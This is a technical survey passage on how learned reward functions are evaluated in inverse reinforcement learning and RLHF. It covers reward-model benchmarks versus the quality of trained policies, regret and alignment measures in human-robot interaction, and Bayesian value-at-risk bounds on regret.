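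A second experiment shows the cause more clearly. An agent in a 20 × 20 grid earns reward for staying in one of two rooms connected by a narrow doorway. With a single neural network as the reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks instead, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers' performance hardly changed. The samplers had spent most of their time in the rewarded room, so the networks had little data on the other one. A single network sometimes gave a cell there a high reward that could lead a new policy to it, and averaging reduced these errors.

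This failure doesn't always occur. In a 10 × 10 grid, training the sampler longer didn't noticeably hurt the relearners, even though the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to rise after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues also cite an IRL method by Ni and colleagues whose relearners matched the expert.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

Later work on language models has tested on a larger scale how well a fixed reward trains a new policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train a language model to give answers that score highly. Because this second step takes a lot of compute, they often choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak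 positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one correct and three incorrect answers. In the first experiment, each of 113 reward models picked the best of 16 answers written by the same language model. The reward models' average performance on seven tests, including mathematics and coding, had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores.

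The second experiment used 17 reward models to train that language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar policies, about as good as a model trained directly on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3. But performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts, and this happened with some of the highest-scoring reward models.

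Picking one of 16 answers only requires the reward model to rank answers from a fixed language model. Training the language model changes its answers, so the reward model must also rank the new ones correctly. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, which may hide differences in how much the policies deteriorated later. A developer without a trusted test of quality couldn't choose the checkpoint this way.

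Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give an example of such deterioration. They compared two language models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that explain their reasoning before choosing the better answer. Their accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each to train the same smaller model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but average test performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

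They attribute the collapse to RRM-32B often making the right choice for the wrong reason. On one benchmark, 59.0% of its correct choices came with reasoning that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Two reward models are too few to establish this as the cause, and Gemini-3-Pro both prepared the reference explanations and graded the matches. The collapse still shows that equally accurate reward models can produce policies of unequal quality.

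A benchmark closer to the intended use may help, but the evidence is weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of PPO training, against 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternative benchmarks. All three coefficients are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six reward models were ranked. With six models, a correlation of 0.37 can easily arise by chance.

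*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, whereas training also depends on the gaps between them. If a policy's current answers all get nearly the same reward, a method such as PPO has little to learn from. Let v be the variance of the reward over the policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3).

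Suppose a policy in the corridor enters A once in 1,000 visits and otherwise enters B and C equally often. The true reward, scaled to (1, 0.6, 0), has a variance of 0.09 under this policy. A learned reward of (1, 0.01, 0) ranks the rooms correctly, but its variance is 0.001. All else being equal, the theorem's minimum training time is about 4.5 times longer with the learned reward. A perfect optimiser would have zero regret with either reward, but a rollout evaluation with limited training could find a loss for the learned reward.

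Razin and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified class of policies, training on a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the true return arbitrarily more slowly than training on an almost completely inaccurate one. The variance of the reward also depends on the policy, so the same reward model can work well for one language model and poorly for another. They report that experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory, and that a learned reward sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward. A control run on the true reward therefore can't fully separate errors in the reward from difficulties in training.

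The argument about variance doesn't depend on how the reward was learned, so it also applies to IRL. The correlations transfer less well. Language-model training starts with a capable policy and usually penalises it for moving far from where it started, while many IRL evaluations train a policy from scratch. An IRL learner also has no labelled pairs of answers. Its closest equivalent to accuracy is how well the learned reward predicts demonstrations kept out of training. But if an optimal demonstrator always enters A, this test can't distinguish (10, 6, 0) from (10, 0, 6), however many demonstrations are used.

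### Measures in human-robot interaction

Researchers in human-robot interaction also use predictive tests, which score how well the learned weights predict a user's choices between trajectories. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe these tests alongside regret-like measures and measures of weight error, such as alignment. Predictive tests work with real users because they don't require knowing the users' true weights, but the results depend on which choices the test includes.

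Measures based on true return also depend on the task. Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew 100 random weight vectors for each of three robot problems and treated every vector as a possible estimate of every other. They checked whether estimates that collected a large share of the achievable reward in one task also did so in another. The average correlation was 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for an arm serving drinks. Individual correlations ranged from −0.57 to 1.00. In some driving tasks, almost any estimate was close to optimal for most users, so low regret there was little evidence that the robot had learned what the user wanted.

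Alignment did not reliably predict reward. For one simulated user, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 yielded less than a quarter of the normalised reward, while for others nearly all estimates with an alignment above 0.5 were close to optimal. Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend testing on several tasks, possibly chosen to be difficult. They generated their estimates randomly rather than with a learning algorithm, so the correlations may differ for the errors real algorithms make.

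The two kinds of measure sometimes agree. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that its findings for normalised regret generally also held for the squared error of the learned reward. Each reward in that study was four numbers, one for each tile colour, scaled to unit length, which removes differences in scale as one common source of disagreement.

Comparing regret between situations is also difficult. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024), which studies robots that must predict how people will move, criticizes ordinary regret for treating equal losses of reward as equally serious in every situation. It instead scores the robot's decision by the probability a softmax model assigns to it among the available alternatives. This score accounts for context, but it depends on the softmax model.

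*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), a study with 101 participants, reports both alignment and regret. Its regret is computed by drawing a set of weights from the robot's current beliefs, finding the best trajectory for those weights, scoring it with the true weights, and averaging the loss over many draws. The learner in the earlier example was 70% sure of (10, 6, 0) when A closed. If that reward is true, its average loss by this measure is 1.8, yet it would enter B and lose nothing if it acted on its average reward. The measure therefore tracks how much the robot has learned, but it can overstate the loss caused by the remaining uncertainty.

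### Bounding regret without the true reward

Outside a benchmark, evaluators often train a policy and ask people to judge its behaviour. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the reward was also trained on human approval, so whatever misled people during training can mislead them again during evaluation.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the regret from the demonstrations instead. They use Bayesian IRL to draw many reward functions from the posterior and calculate a given policy's regret under each. They then sort these losses and find a value that a chosen share α of the posterior doesn't exceed. In finance, this is called the value at risk. With α = 0.95 and 1,000 samples, the obvious estimate is the 950th smallest loss. To allow for sampling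 error, Brown and Niekum go further up the list, to position

k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

where N is the number of samples and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. This gives the 961st loss. The two percentages mean different things: α is the share of the posterior that the bound covers, and the confidence level only concerns the random sampling. The formula treats the samples as independent, although the Markov chain that generates them makes each sample depend on the previous one.

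Brown and Niekum tested the method in 200 random 9 × 9 gridworlds. With α = 0.95, the bound was at least as high as the true regret in 98% of them. It exceeded the true regret by an average of 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. An older bound by Syed and Schapire, which holds for any reward, gave 142.59 and 47.53. Given the discount factor and the limits on the weights, no policy in these worlds can have a regret above 10, so the older bound provided no information.

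The posterior also helped rank policies in a driving simulator. Brown and Niekum gave the method one demonstration of safe driving, in which the demonstrator changed lanes at random but never hit another car.

| Policy | Collisions | Posterior bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

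The worst-case bound compares how often the policy and the demonstrator encounter each feature, then assumes that only the feature with the largest difference matters. The safe policy used the right lane more than the demonstrator did, so the bound ranked it last. The posterior gave little weight to rewards that depend only on lanes, because they don't explain why the demonstrator avoided other cars.

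The bound's accuracy depends on the model behind the posterior, which assumes a softmax demonstrator, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a prior over the weights. In the gridworlds, Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from much the same distribution that the learner used as its prior, which favours the method. They also tested demonstrators who took a random action 20% of the time. The bounds remained accurate for values of the softmax parameter β above 1 and up to 10, but with β = 50 they were often below the true regret. With unlimited data from a softmax demonstrator, a wrong β would only rescale the learned reward. Here, a β that was too high made the learner overconfident because it treated mistakes as strong evidence.

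Value at risk also does not measure the size of losses beyond its cut-off. If a policy has a loss of 0 with probability 0.96 and a loss of 6 with probability 0.04, its 95% value at risk is 0. Brown and Niekum note that other risk measures could be used instead, including conditional value at risk, which averages the losses beyond the cut-off.

The main practical obstacle is that Bayesian IRL has to solve an MDP for every reward it samples. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) makes sampling much faster by using preferences between demonstrations. It draws tens of thousands of rewards for Atari games in minutes on a laptop and uses the resulting performance bounds to rank policies. These bounds depend on accurate preferences, a Markov chain that converges quickly, and features learned in advance. If those features omit something people care about,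 every sampled reward will omit it too.

Researchers also use the bound to decide which demonstrations to collect. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) chooses queries that should reduce the bound. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. They divide regret by the gap between the best policy's return and a random policy's return, and the robot stops asking for demonstrations once the bound on this ratio falls below a chosen threshold. The ratio can exceed 1, unlike regret divided by the full range of returns. With A closed, the best policy earns 6 and a random policy earns 3, so an agent that always enters C, and earns 0, has a ratio of 2.

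In a 5 × 5 gridworld, the bound was close to 0 after five or six demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee would have required about 1.6 million demonstrations to reach a threshold of 0.1 in similar worlds. Trinh and colleagues also tried stopping once the learned policy no longer changed. That rule was wrong far more often, because several similar demonstrations in a row can leave a bad policy unchanged. When they added mistakes to the demonstrations, the robot falsely declared it had seen enough in fewer than 5% of cases, as long as less than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

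Eleven people then taught the robot two simulated tasks. With the posterior bound, the robot needed demonstrations in 22% and 25% of the states, compared with 45% to 69% for the alternative stopping rules. Participants rated the policies learned with the bound higher on average, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The ratings measure participants' satisfaction with the policies and don't directly test whether the bound held.

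More demonstrations can't always lower a posterior bound, because some of the uncertainty may come from partial identifiability. The earlier learner, for example, began with every room value between 0 and 1 equally likely and then saw an optimal agent enter A. If A closes, always entering B has a 95% value at risk of 0.54. That figure depends on the prior for B and C, and further recordings with A open would not change it.
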